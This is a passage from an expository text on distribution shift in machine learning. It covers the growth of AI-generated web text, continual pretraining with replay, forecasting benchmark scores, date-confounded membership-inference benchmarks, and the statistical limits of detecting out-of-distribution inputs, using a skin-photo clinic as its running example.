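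Different parts of the web changed at different speeds. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was 30% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was also higher on small, poorly connected sites than on prominent ones.

A crawler that visited more small sites each year would therefore find more AI text even if no site changed. To check for this, Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, which measures how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. If tier $j$ has a share $w_j$ of the pages and a share $p_j$ of its pages contain AI text, the overall change between two dates is

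$$\Delta\theta=\sum_j \bar{w}_j\,\Delta p_j+\sum_j \bar{p}_j\,\Delta w_j$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from the first date to the second and a bar means the average of the two dates. The first sum is the change within the tiers, and the second is the effect of a changing mix of tiers. Between December 2021 and August 2026, the overall share rose by 21.7 percentage points. By their figures, about 21 of those points came from within the tiers and only about half a point from the changing mix. So in this case, unlike in 2017, the pages themselves had changed.

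The direction of the trend is clearer than its level. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), who carried out the Pew study, used the same main detector and found significant signs of AI authorship on just 10% of English pages in the July 2026 crawl. They did not correct for text the detector missed. Even if it missed as much as in the example above and had a false positive rate of 1%, the corrected figure would be only about 13%, so most of the gap between the studies must have other causes. The two studies set different thresholds for flagging a page, and Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other standard text, then excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters left.

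Pew also found signs of AI authorship in 35% of the pages from the same July crawl that had a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Pages with dates are not a random sample of the web, but the difference between 10% and 35% gives some idea of how much old pages can hide a change in what people publish now.

Web text is also the main training material for new language models. The web's content next year will therefore depend partly on models trained on it in earlier years, and on which of those models people use.

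### A separate model for each year

A difference between two years might be real but too small to affect a model. To test this, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate language model with 411 million parameters on each year of each corpus, using about 8.2 billion tokens from that year alone. They tested each model on text from all the years in its corpus.

Some years, like some datasets, are easier to predict than others, so Thomas and colleagues used the excess loss

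$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t)$$

where $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$. This compares the model with one that trained on the right year. An excess loss of 0.05, for example, means that the perplexity is about 5% higher.

In all three corpora, the excess loss grew smoothly as the gap in years between the training text and the test text widened. It grew faster when the training text was older than the test text than when it was newer. One likely reason is that later crawls revisit many old pages and new pages still discuss old events, while a crawl from 2014 contains nothing about 2020. Developers always face the harder direction, because they train a model on past text and use it in the future.

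DCLM-Baseline, which stops in 2022, showed the same pattern, so AI-generated text can't be the whole explanation. But the experiment doesn't separate changes in the world from changes in crawling. A model trained on a crawl from 2015 would do worse on one from 2018 partly because the later crawl covered sites the earlier one didn't.

### Keeping a model up to date

Retraining a large model from scratch for every new crawl would be very expensive, so the TiC-LM benchmark tests cheaper ways of updating one. Li and colleagues divided English text from 114 monthly crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024, into separate training sets with up to 2.9 trillion tokens in total. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on the first month, then updated them with one month of data at a time, without using any later crawls.

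The simplest method was to train on each new month alone. This table compares models updated in this way, at every stage of the process, with a reference model trained on all 114 months together. It covers only text dated later than the latest month each updated model had seen:

| Type of text | Extra perplexity on later text |
|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch | 19% |
| Web pages in general | 16% |
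| Stack Overflow answers | 15% |
| News pages | 10% |
| Documentation for NumPy | 7% |
| Wikipedia pages | 6% |
| Answers to mathematics questions | 1% |

The software library NumPy dates from 1995 and PyTorch only from 2016, so the early models' training data contained nothing about PyTorch. The ranking is only rough, because the test texts cover different periods. The PyTorch documentation, for instance, starts in 2021, which makes the average time gap longer.

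Models trained only on new months also got worse at old text. On crawls they had already seen, their perplexity was about 9% higher than the reference model's. The best remedy was replay, which means mixing older text into each update. When half of each update came from earlier months and the learning rate fell gradually over the years, the models did about as well on old crawls as a series of models that Li and colleagues retrained from scratch roughly every two years. They did slightly better on current crawls, because the retrained models were often out of date. The seven rounds of retraining took 2.6 times as much compute as the updates.

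Replay didn't help with every source. When each update used equal amounts of data from every month so far, perplexity on current text was about 13% higher for the PyTorch documentation and 4% higher for Stack Overflow than without replay. It was about 5% lower for mathematics answers and 3% lower for the NumPy documentation.

The answers to mathematics questions change little from year to year, yet models trained only on new crawls became worse at predicting them. Li and colleagues found that crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for this purpose, so the decline probably occurred because later crawls contained less relevant text.

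Öncel and colleagues studied a shorter update and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They took six published models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on FineWeb-Edu text from up to sixteen months of crawls after each model's cutoff, the date its original training data ends. They tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about daily news. Five of the six improved on news from after the cutoff, and five improved on earlier news. Every model's average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original.

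The models also forgot a lot, which these averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about news from before the cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model went from wrong to right on 26% of the questions and from right to wrong on 9%. Across 191 comparisons, models lost about six correct answers for every ten they gained.

Öncel and colleagues attribute the improvement on older news mainly to revisited pages, which act as accidental replay. That is plausible, but it can't fully explain the lack of net forgetting, because Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month, so their crawls overlapped too, and their models still forgot old web text. The studies measured different things over different periods, though. Predicting every word of a page from 2014 requires familiarity with its style and formatting, while answering a question about old news requires only one fact.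 In Li and colleagues' own tests on names in Wikipedia, models without replay did fairly well.

Thomas and colleagues compared training on all earlier text with training on only the latest five years, a simple version of the window from the previous section. The shorter window usually gave lower perplexity on the following year's text for FineWeb and medical abstracts, but made no clear difference for scientific papers from arXiv. Testing both models on the most recent year of target text identified the better one in 97% of cases. When the test text was five years old, the choice on FineWeb was right 51% of the time, which is about chance.

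### Old test scores

A benchmark score can become outdated even if the model stays the same. To measure this, Thomas and colleagues collected twelve datasets of dated examples on subjects such as patents, court cases, medicine and computer security. They tested 19 versions of open models, including six that were existing models with an extended reasoning mode switched on. For each model and dataset, they used the scores on examples from earlier years to predict the score on the next year's examples.

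The usual practice of averaging the scores from all earlier years gave an average error of 3.1 percentage points. Repeating the latest year's score reduced the error to 2.0, and Chronos-2, a neural network for forecasting time series, reduced it to 1.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from ignoring older scores. Extending a straight line through the earlier scores gave an error of 2.8, so assuming a linear trend was worse than assuming the latest score wouldn't change.

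Even an improvement of one percentage point can affect which model a developer chooses. In a task of sorting arXiv papers by subject, a developer who chose by the average over earlier years would have picked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in all eleven years tested, though a Qwen model was best in ten of them. The average still gave a lot of weight to the years when Llama had been ahead.

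In the monthly analysis, using the latest score reduced the average error by a fifth but didn't help developers pick the best model. Most of the improvement was the same for all the models. If next month's examples are harder for every model, predicting this makes each forecast more accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged. Chronos-2 also improved the choice of model.

Scores changed even faster on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems released between May 2023 and April 2025. The average forecast error was 15.5 points using all earlier months and 8.5 using the latest month. Some of the models might have seen the older problems during training, which would make their early scores too high. But when Thomas and colleagues based both the forecasts and the scores to be predicted only on problems from after each model's cutoff, using the latest month instead of all earlier months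 still reduced the error by 39%.

### A test that recognized dates

Overlooking changes in text can ruin an experiment. Researchers have developed many membership tests to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training set. An author might use one to find out whether a company trained a model on their books. These tests typically check for signs such as an unusually low loss, because models tend to predict text better after training on it.

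To evaluate a membership test, researchers need texts that were in the training set, called members, and similar texts that were not. If they train the model themselves, they can hold out a random part of the data. For many large models they can't, so they have often chosen texts by date instead. WikiMIA, one of the best-known benchmarks, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The non-members can't be in the training set of a model trained between those dates.

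Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate members from non-members without using a language model. They trained a simple classifier on the words in 80% of the WikiMIA texts and tested it on the rest. With 5% of the non-members mislabeled, it correctly identified 94.7% of the members. The best published membership test, which did use a language model, identified 43.2%. Even a program that only checked whether a text mentioned a date in 2023 or later identified 52.3%.

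The classifier labels about 95% of members and 5% of non-members as members, so the total variation distance between the two groups must be about 0.9 or more. The published test could have reached 43.2% just by responding to differences between old and new text, so its score is no evidence that it detects membership, though it may still do so. Das and colleagues cite another group's finding that membership tests seemed to work better when the time gap between members and non-members was larger, as you would expect if the tests were partly detecting dates.

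Das and colleagues beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks they examined, though by a small margin on some. In a benchmark of image captions, members and non-members differed because of how people had collected them, rather than because of time. The benchmark's creators had taken non-members from a collection in other languages, translated them into English, and then selected captions so that the two groups looked alike on average. With 1% of non-members mislabeled, a search for distinctive words and phrases still identified 8.9% of the members, compared with 2.5% for the best membership test.

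One attempt to remove the effect of time used arXiv papers from February 2023 as members of the training set and papers from March 2023 as non-members. The March papers were still about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, and "iccvfinalcopy" comes from the template of a computer vision conference with a deadline on March 8. The mentions of GPT-4 reflect a lasting change, while the template term comes and goes with the conference calendar.

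The two months could still have been similar overall. Using words that were more common in February, Das and colleagues identified only 2.7% of the members while mislabeling 1% of the non-members, barely more than the 2.5% identified by the best membership test. That result implies only that the total variation distance between the months is at least 0.017. A word that is 25 times more common in one month can be strong evidence about the few papers that contain it, but little evidence about the others.

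Changes in web text over time complicate copyright lawsuits. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that a court would need to know a membership test's false positive rate, which is the probability that the test would wrongly indicate the disputed text was used if the company had trained its model in the same way without it. Nobody outside the company can retrain the model to measure this rate. Running the test on newer articles doesn't measure it either, because the disputed article is older and differs from them in other ways.

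Unpublished drafts from the same period are also a flawed comparison, because people quote and respond to the articles a newspaper publishes but not to the drafts. A model could become familiar with an article's contents from pages that quote or discuss it, without ever training on the article itself.

Zhang and colleagues propose several alternatives, one of which is to plan ahead. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article it publishes. Later, it can rank all the possible numbers by the model's loss on them. If the model's training was independent of the number, then the probability that the true number ranks among the lowest $k$ losses is at most

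$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possibilities, here a billion. If the true number ranks among the lowest thousand, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. This calculation requires no assumption about how articles change over time, because the newspaper itself chose the distribution of the numbers.

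## Can one new input be judged in or out of distribution?

A clinic that receives a new skin photograph would like to know whether it is out of distribution, because the clinic's classifier did well on held-out photographs but may do worse on a different kind. The clinic is in a worse position than the newspaper with its random numbers, because nobody chose the distribution of skin photographs and the clinic has only one example.

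### Four kinds of difference

Under a common definition, data are out of distribution if they come from any distribution other than the training distribution. *Explanation Shift* (2023), for instance, applies the term to any new dataset whose inputs are distributed differently from the training inputs. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, call this definition "difference-in-distribution" and criticize it. They worry that researchers will believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data when that progress holds only in limited cases.

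The definition also doesn't allow for degrees. The arXiv papers of March 2023 had a slightly different distribution from those of February, if only because some of them mentioned GPT-4. By this definition, all the March papers are out of distribution, including the many that would not have looked unusual in February.

Farquhar and Gal distinguish four kinds of out-of-distribution data instead. For a classifier trained on one clinic's photographs of moles, examples might be:

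| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Transformed distribution | The same photographs with blur or noise added |
| Related distribution | Photographs of moles from another clinic |
| Complement distribution | Photographs of dogs, or of a disease missing from the training set |
| Synthetic distribution | Computer-generated moles whose color deliberately contradicts the diagnosis |

Blurring a photograph doesn't change the diagnosis, so the classifier should still give one. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) describes such cases as changes in $P(X)$ but not in $P(Y|X)$. If the photograph shows a dog, every diagnosis is wrong, so the classifier should decline to answer. A method that handles blurred photographs well may therefore be useless for photographs of dogs.

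Even within one kind, there may be no natural boundary between in and out of distribution. The subtitle of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) refers to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains make a heap. The paper's test collection has 64 sets of 5,000 generated images, arranged by how far their content and appearance have shifted.

### Ten times as likely, and still probably in distribution

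Even if we know both distributions exactly, a single input seldom shows which one it came from, because it is usually possible under both. A six is only weak evidence for the loaded die from the first section, because a fair die also rolls sixes. A seven would prove that the roll came from neither die. But nobody knows exactly which photographs a distribution can produce, so we can rarely rule out a photograph in this way.

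Let $p$ be the density of the reference distribution, $q$ the density of some other source, and $\pi$ the share of inputs that come from that source. (A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input $x$ came from the other source is

$$P(\text{other}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

Suppose 1% of a clinic's photographs come from a faulty camera, and a greenish tint is ten times as common in those as in the rest. A photograph with the tint then has only a 9% chance of being from the faulty camera. For example, if 50% of the faulty camera's photographs and 5% of the others have the tint, then 10,000 photographs will include 50 tinted ones from the faulty camera and 495 from the others. The density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which is 10 here, would have to be about 100 for an even chance, and 1,000 for a 91% chance.

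The clinic can estimate $p$ from its own collection, but $q$ is the density of something it may never have seen. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) credits the computer scientist Christopher Bishop with the idea of treating the problem as a choice between two distributions, and argues that the successful methods differ mainly in how they construct the second one. The second distribution must be restricted in some way, because for any photograph we can imagine a source that produces only that photograph and would always explain it better than the reference distribution does.

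### A fourth hospital

Whether an input counts as in distribution also depends on the reference distribution. Suppose a developer measures the average color of each tissue image as a single number. The training set comes from three hospitals, whose images average 90, 98 and 112, with a standard deviation of 1 within each hospital. A new image has a value of 105.

An image with a value of 105 is seven standard deviations from the nearest hospital averages. Fewer than one image in a hundred billion would be that far from its own hospital's average, so the image almost certainly didn't come from any of the three. But the three averages have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 11, so 105 would be an ordinary value for an image from a hospital that nobody has sampled yet.

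Both conclusions are correct. If the classifier has only learned to handle three particular stains, the developer should compare the image with those from the three hospitals. If the developer treated the hospitals as a sample from a larger population, as in two-level sampling, they should expect new hospitals to have new colors, and this one is no evidence that the population has changed.

Data from three hospitals reveals little about that population, however. Even if all hospitals are exchangeable, there is a 50% chance that the fourth one's average falls outside the range of the first three, since each of the four is equally likely to have the highest or the lowest average. More varied training data helps, but *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that even with broad pretraining, the target distribution does not exactly match the training mixture.

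### Flagging whatever has low density

Flagging every input with a low $p(x)$ avoids using the unknown $q$, but it can misclassify inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The reference distribution is normal with mean 0, the other source is normal with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A value of −3 has a very low density under the reference distribution, but its density under the other source is about 3,000 times lower, so the value is nearly certain to be in distribution even though it is unusual. A value of 2 is less unusual under the reference distribution but more than seven times as probable under the other source.

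High density isn't good evidence that an input is in distribution either, especially in many dimensions. For example, if each input consists of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers, the density is highest at the origin, where all of them are zero. But an input's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 1,000 squares that each average 1, so it is usually close to 1,000, and the distance is close to $\sqrt{1000}\approx31.6$. About 99% of samples are between 29.8 and 33.4 from the origin. The density at the origin is about $10^{217}$ times higher than at a typical sample, but in practice no sample will land near it, because the region around the origin has so little volume.

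A source that produced only points close to the origin would therefore get very high density scores despite being completely unlike the reference distribution. Something similar may happen with real images. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles have given higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* attributes the surprise at this result to confusing a lack of samples with a low density.

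One remedy is to test for typicality, which means accepting inputs whose log density is close to the average for the distribution. For $N$ inputs $x_1,\ldots,x_N$, the condition is

$$\left|H+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i)\right|\le\epsilon$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(X)$, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. In the example with 1,000 numbers, this amounts to checking whether the distance from the origin is close to 31.6, so the test correctly rejects the origin.

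The distance test would still accept a list of 1,000 ones, since that point is exactly $\sqrt{1000}$ from the origin. It would also accept a list with 31.6 in the first place and zeros everywhere else, although in practice a standard normal number will never be that large. A test of the average would catch the first list, and a test of the largest number would catch the second, but we have to think of these tests first. Li and colleagues object more generally that different notions of typicality lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

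### Diameters and areas

Density has another weakness, which has nothing to do with high dimensions or poor estimates. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the ranking of inputs by density depends on the units in which we describe them. If $f$ is an invertible change of description, the new density is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

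where the last factor corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Stretching spreads the same probability over more room and lowers the density.

Suppose the diameters of round moles have a density of 0.06 per millimeter at 1 mm and 0.10 per millimeter at 4 mm. Judged by density, the 4 mm mole looks more normal. If we instead describe the moles by area, $\pi d^2/4$ for a diameter of $d$, we have to divide each density by $\pi d/2$. This gives 0.038 per square millimeter for the small mole and 0.016 for the large one, so the small mole now looks more normal, even though the moles haven't changed and all four densities are exact.

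A more extreme choice is to replace each diameter with its percentile. Percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so every mole gets the same density, and neither a density threshold nor the typicality test can reject anything. Le Lan and Dinh explain that, under weak conditions, a similar change of description exists for data in many dimensions. They also show how to construct one that alters only a single dimension and makes the densities follow any ranking an adversary wants.

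Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detection method should give the same answer under every continuous invertible change in how the data is represented. According to TransferLab, a group at the German organization appliedAI, a conference rejected their paper mainly because the reviewers disagreed with this principle. The reviewers had some reason to disagree, since people store images as pixels partly because similar pictures then have similar numbers, and a method may legitimately exploit that. But the method's success then depends on the choice of pixels as well as on the distribution, and its users should defend that choice, which is roughly what Le Lan and Dinh conclude.

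The density ratio in Bayes' rule doesn't have this problem. Switching from diameters to areas divides $p$ and $q$ by the same factor, which cancels. But to calculate the ratio, we again need to know $q$.

### Learning to detect what is absent from the training set

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically whether an algorithm can learn a good detector from examples of the reference distribution alone. At test time, an unknown share of the inputs come from another distribution. They call detection learnable for a class of problems if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector on every problem in the class as its training set grows.

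If the class contains every possible pair of distributions, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where there is no real choice of detector. This is because some inputs are possible under both distributions. Suppose an input is equally probable under both. The best detector accepts it if out-of-distribution inputs are rare and flags it if they are in the majority. The training set is the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't use it to choose between accepting and flagging the input.

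Fang and colleagues prove that even without such overlap, detection is unlearnable if the available detectors have a finite VC dimension, any given input would be flagged by at least one of them, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is what makes learning possible. For detectors made from fully connected neural networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible images of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of gray, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

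Detection can sometimes be learned if the reference distribution is one of a finite list. For a bounded input space, it is then learnable exactly when, for each reference distribution on the list, a single detector can be nearly the best both at accepting its inputs and at flagging every kind of out-of-distribution input that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

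Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought these results too pessimistic because detectors often do reasonably well on benchmarks. They distinguished uniform from non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size, fixed in advance, that is enough for every problem in the class. Non-uniform learnability lets the number of examples depend on the problem and only requires that the algorithm eventually stop with a good detector.

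The computer with a billion stored points, from the section on recovering a distribution, illustrates the difference. Suppose outsiders come from a second computer with a billion other random points. After 1,000 draws from the first computer, an algorithm can't distinguish its next point from one of the second computer's, because both will almost certainly be new. But the algorithm can keep drawing until nearly every draw is a repeat, then flag everything it hasn't seen. This works for any finite number of stored points, though the algorithm can't determine beforehand how many draws it will need. If the first source might be continuous, its draws may never repeat.

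Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if all we know is that the two supports don't overlap, detection isn't even non-uniformly learnable, whatever detectors are available. This also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Further assumptions help:

| Assumption | Learnable without a fixed sample size | Learnable with a fixed sample size |
|---|---|---|
| The supports don't overlap | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the reference support has a known maximum width |
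| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the reference support has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the reference support is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The same, and the reference distribution has a density | Yes | No |

If the in-distribution and out-of-distribution supports are a known distance apart, a detector can accept any input closer than that distance to a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an out-of-distribution input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples fill the in-distribution support. But if that support is a ten-dimensional unit cube and the known distance is 0.1, filling it would take nearly four billion examples, even if the regions around them didn't overlap.

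Smoothness also works, because a smooth density has to fall gradually to zero before it reaches the other distribution's support, so few inputs lie close to the border. If the support is convex, the detector can accept everything between the training examples, such as every point inside the polygon they form in two dimensions. This fails if nearly all the probability lies on the edge of a circle, because a polygon with its corners on the circle misses the rest of the edge.

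These results help explain why detectors often work. But every assumption in the table is partly about out-of-distribution inputs, so a developer who has never seen any can't check it.

### Dogs that look like cats

Many practical detectors reuse a classifier already trained on the reference distribution instead of estimating a density. Some flag inputs for which the classifier's prediction is uncertain, for example because it gives no label a high probability. Others flag inputs whose features, the numbers the classifier calculates just before choosing a label, are far from those of the training examples.

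Li and colleagues argue that such detectors measure the wrong thing. A classifier can learn to separate cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The feature-based score ranked a random dog as stranger than a random image from the three training classes with probability 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5.

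A classifier's uncertainty doesn't reliably show whether an input is out of distribution. An image that shows both a desk and a lamp may leave the classifier uncertain between two labels, although such images are common in its training set. An out-of-distribution image can resemble one class strongly enough to get a confident label. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images. On average, the uncertainty-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of the out-of-distribution images.

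The rates were even higher for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With the same kind of threshold, the detector accepted at least 95% of the examples from one outside dataset and 92% from another. The first dataset, SNLI, sets the same task with different sentences, so it isn't obvious that a detector should reject its examples. Rejecting them is unnecessary if the model can answer them correctly.

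Several proposed improvements disappointed too:

- Larger models helped only slowly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet and a set of similar outsiders, to see how well any detector could do with those features. Even with the largest model's features, it ranked a familiar image as stranger than an outsider more than 5% of the time. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a nonlinear classifier might have done better.
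- Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of outsiders improved detection on most benchmarks. But it reduced the classifier's accuracy on transformed images, such as corrupted ones, by more than 10%.
- Adding a class for "anything else" worked only for outsiders similar to the training examples of that class. A network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It then put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice.
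- Combining several models and flagging inputs on which they disagree becomes less useful with more data, because the models come to agree. The outsiders don't disappear just because the training set has grown.

The dog experiment is the most persuasive of these because it isolates the cause. The percentages depend more on which out-of-distribution inputs are chosen, and many of the benchmark images that count as out-of-distribution for ImageNet contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. But they argue that a detector can do well on a benchmark without measuring the probability that an input came from a different distribution, so it may not do as well on other out-of-distribution inputs.

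### Looking for errors instead

Perhaps the clinic only needs to know whether the classifier will get a photograph wrong, not where the photograph came from. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes detecting inputs outside the model's scope, whatever their origin. Its experiments show that a monitor can be very good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs and still give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor with the best detection results isn't necessarily the best at catching the model's errors.

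Suppose a classifier gets 8% of 900 images from familiar hospitals wrong, and 20% of 100 images from a new hospital. That makes 72 errors on familiar images and 20 on new ones. A perfect detector of new hospitals would flag all 100 new images, catching only 20 of the 92 errors and discarding 80 correct answers.

Li and colleagues also think that developers should often aim for a classifier that works at the new hospital, rather than a detector that flags its images. The two aims can conflict because developers design networks to give the same answer when an image shifts or gets noisier, which makes the answer a poor signal that anything has changed.

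To train or test an error monitor, developers need examples they know the classifier got wrong, and these come from inputs they already have. The monitor may do well on those examples and still miss a confident diagnosis of a dog. The clinic would have good reason to use both an error monitor and an out-of-distribution detector, especially if some inputs have no correct label.

### What a clinic can guarantee

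Whatever score a detector uses, it is possible to control how often it flags ordinary inputs. Suppose the clinic has a calibration set, which is $n$ photographs that played no part in building the detector. It calculates a strangeness score $s_i$ for each of them and a score $s$ for the new photograph. The conformal p-value of the new photograph is

$$\text{p-value}=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

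With 999 calibration photographs, nine of which are at least as strange as the new one, the p-value is 0.01. If the new photograph and the calibration photographs are exchangeable, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the strangest, the second strangest and so on. A clinic that flags photographs with a p-value of 0.01 or less therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

This works for any number of pixels and for any score, including a bad one, and it doesn't require knowing $p$ or $q$. It uses the same reasoning as the ranks in the betting game from the section on changing sources. There are some limits, though:

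The 1% false alarm rate is an average over calibration sets. For a particular set of 999 photographs, the long-run rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The 1% is also an average over patients, so the detector could flag every example of a rare but familiar type of mole and still meet the guarantee.

A p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean the photograph has a 99% chance of being an outsider. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs are outsiders, and a detector that flags p-values of 0.01 or below catches 60 of them. It will also flag about 99 of the 9,900 ordinary photographs, so only about 38% of the flagged photographs will be outsiders.

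Nor does the guarantee promise that the detector will catch anything. No detector with a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ can flag more than a share of

$$\alpha+\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

of the inputs from a source $Q$, where TV is the total variation distance from the reference distribution $P$. If the loaded die is the reference, a test with a 5% false alarm rate can flag at most 13% of a fair die's rolls.

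Several inputs from the same source provide much more evidence than one. In the faulty camera example, suppose we know that one camera took three independent photographs, and all three have the tint. Their density ratios multiply to 1,000, so the chance that they came from the faulty camera is 91% instead of 9%. A two-sample test also combines evidence from several inputs, but it doesn't require either density. It compares a batch of new inputs with a batch of reference inputs to check whether the difference is too large to be due to chance.

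Suppose outsiders' strangeness scores average half a standard deviation higher than those of ordinary inputs, and both follow normal distributions. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a large reference set, a test on one input would catch 13% of outsiders. A test on the average score of 25 inputs from the same outside source would detect the difference 80% of the time, and with 100 inputs it would almost always detect it. But the test would show only that the batch differs. If just one of the 25 inputs were an outsider, it would hardly affect the average, and the test would probably miss it.

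The choice of reference causes the most trouble with batches. A hundred images from a fourth hospital share a scanner and a stain, so they are not exchangeable with images from the first three, and an image-level test will readily flag them as different. To test whether the hospital itself is unusual among hospitals, the developer would have to give each hospital one score and rank the scores. With three known hospitals, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4. A p-value of 0.01 would require at least 99 known hospitals, however many images each provided.

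### When ordinary inputs change

All of this assumes that today's ordinary inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set, and with drift they aren't. Suppose a clinic sets its threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, and the scores follow a normal distribution. If its patients' photographs later score half a standard deviation stranger on average, perhaps because new phones process colors differently, the clinic will flag 3.4% of them. If the shift is one standard deviation, it will flag 9.2%. Whether these are false alarms depends again on the reference, because the photographs differ from the old ones but are now what the clinic normally receives.

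A limit on the drift gives a limit on the damage. Suppose the source drifts by at most $D$ per example, as Bartlett assumed. If the examples are independent and the latest $n$ serve as the calibration set, the false alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha+nD$$

This follows from swapping the new example with the one from $i$ steps earlier. Their distributions are at most $iD$ apart, so the swap changes the probability of any event by at most $2iD$. Averaging this bound over all $n+1$ positions, from $i=0$ (the new example itself) to $i=n$, gives $nD$.

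With $D=0.00001$ and 999 calibration examples, a nominal rate of 1% could become 2%. With 9,999 examples, the clinic could calculate p-values as small as 0.0001, but the nominal 1% could become 11%. Choosing the size of a calibration set therefore involves the same compromise as choosing the size of a window for estimating a distribution.

Replacing the calibration set regularly keeps the false alarm rate close to its target, but it can also hide a slow change. Suppose the scores rise by a tenth of a standard deviation every month. A clinic that always calibrates on the previous month's photographs will flag about 1.3% of the new ones each month and see nothing wrong. After five years, the scores will have risen by six standard deviations, and a detector still calibrated on the original photographs would flag nearly everything. The clinic needs the recent calibration set to judge whether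 a photograph is unusual today, and the original set to measure how far its patients' photographs have moved since it trained the classifier.

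## When is a test set outside the training distribution?

Whether a test set is out of distribution depends on the model's training set, so the same benchmark can be out of distribution for one model and in distribution for another. Researchers often apply the label based only on where the test examples came from, which the makers of a test set usually report. For example, a benchmark of drawings may seem out of distribution if models usually learn from photographs, but a particular model's training set could include drawings too.

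### Drawings among the photographs

For years, researchers trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. To test whether the classifiers could recognize the same objects in other styles, they built benchmarks of sketches, paintings and clip art, and the classifiers did badly. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, did far better. It was trained to match images with captions, using a vast number of pairs from the web. Many researchers took its scores as a sign that it could generalize beyond its training distribution.

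The web contains many drawings, though, so CLIP may have done well simply because it had trained on them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The paper calls drawings, paintings and similar images renditions, and it distinguishes two ways the training data can overlap with a benchmark of renditions. Sample contamination means that the training set contains copies or near-copies of the test images. Domain contamination means that it contains other images of the same kind, as when a model is tested on a sketch of a violin that was not in its training set but has trained on many other sketches.

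An earlier study with the same first author had removed the training images most similar to six popular test sets, and CLIP still did well, so near-copies were not the main explanation for its performance. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions, so the sketches were still a kind of image the model had trained on.

To remove the whole domain, they first had to identify the images in it. They started with about 200 million LAION images, from which other researchers had already removed near-duplicates, and labeled 19,000 of them by hand. They labeled an image "natural" if it had fine, realistic texture, even if it was a high-quality computer rendering, and a "rendition" if its texture was flat or simplified. They put collages, images that consist mainly of text and other hard cases in a third class, "ambiguous".

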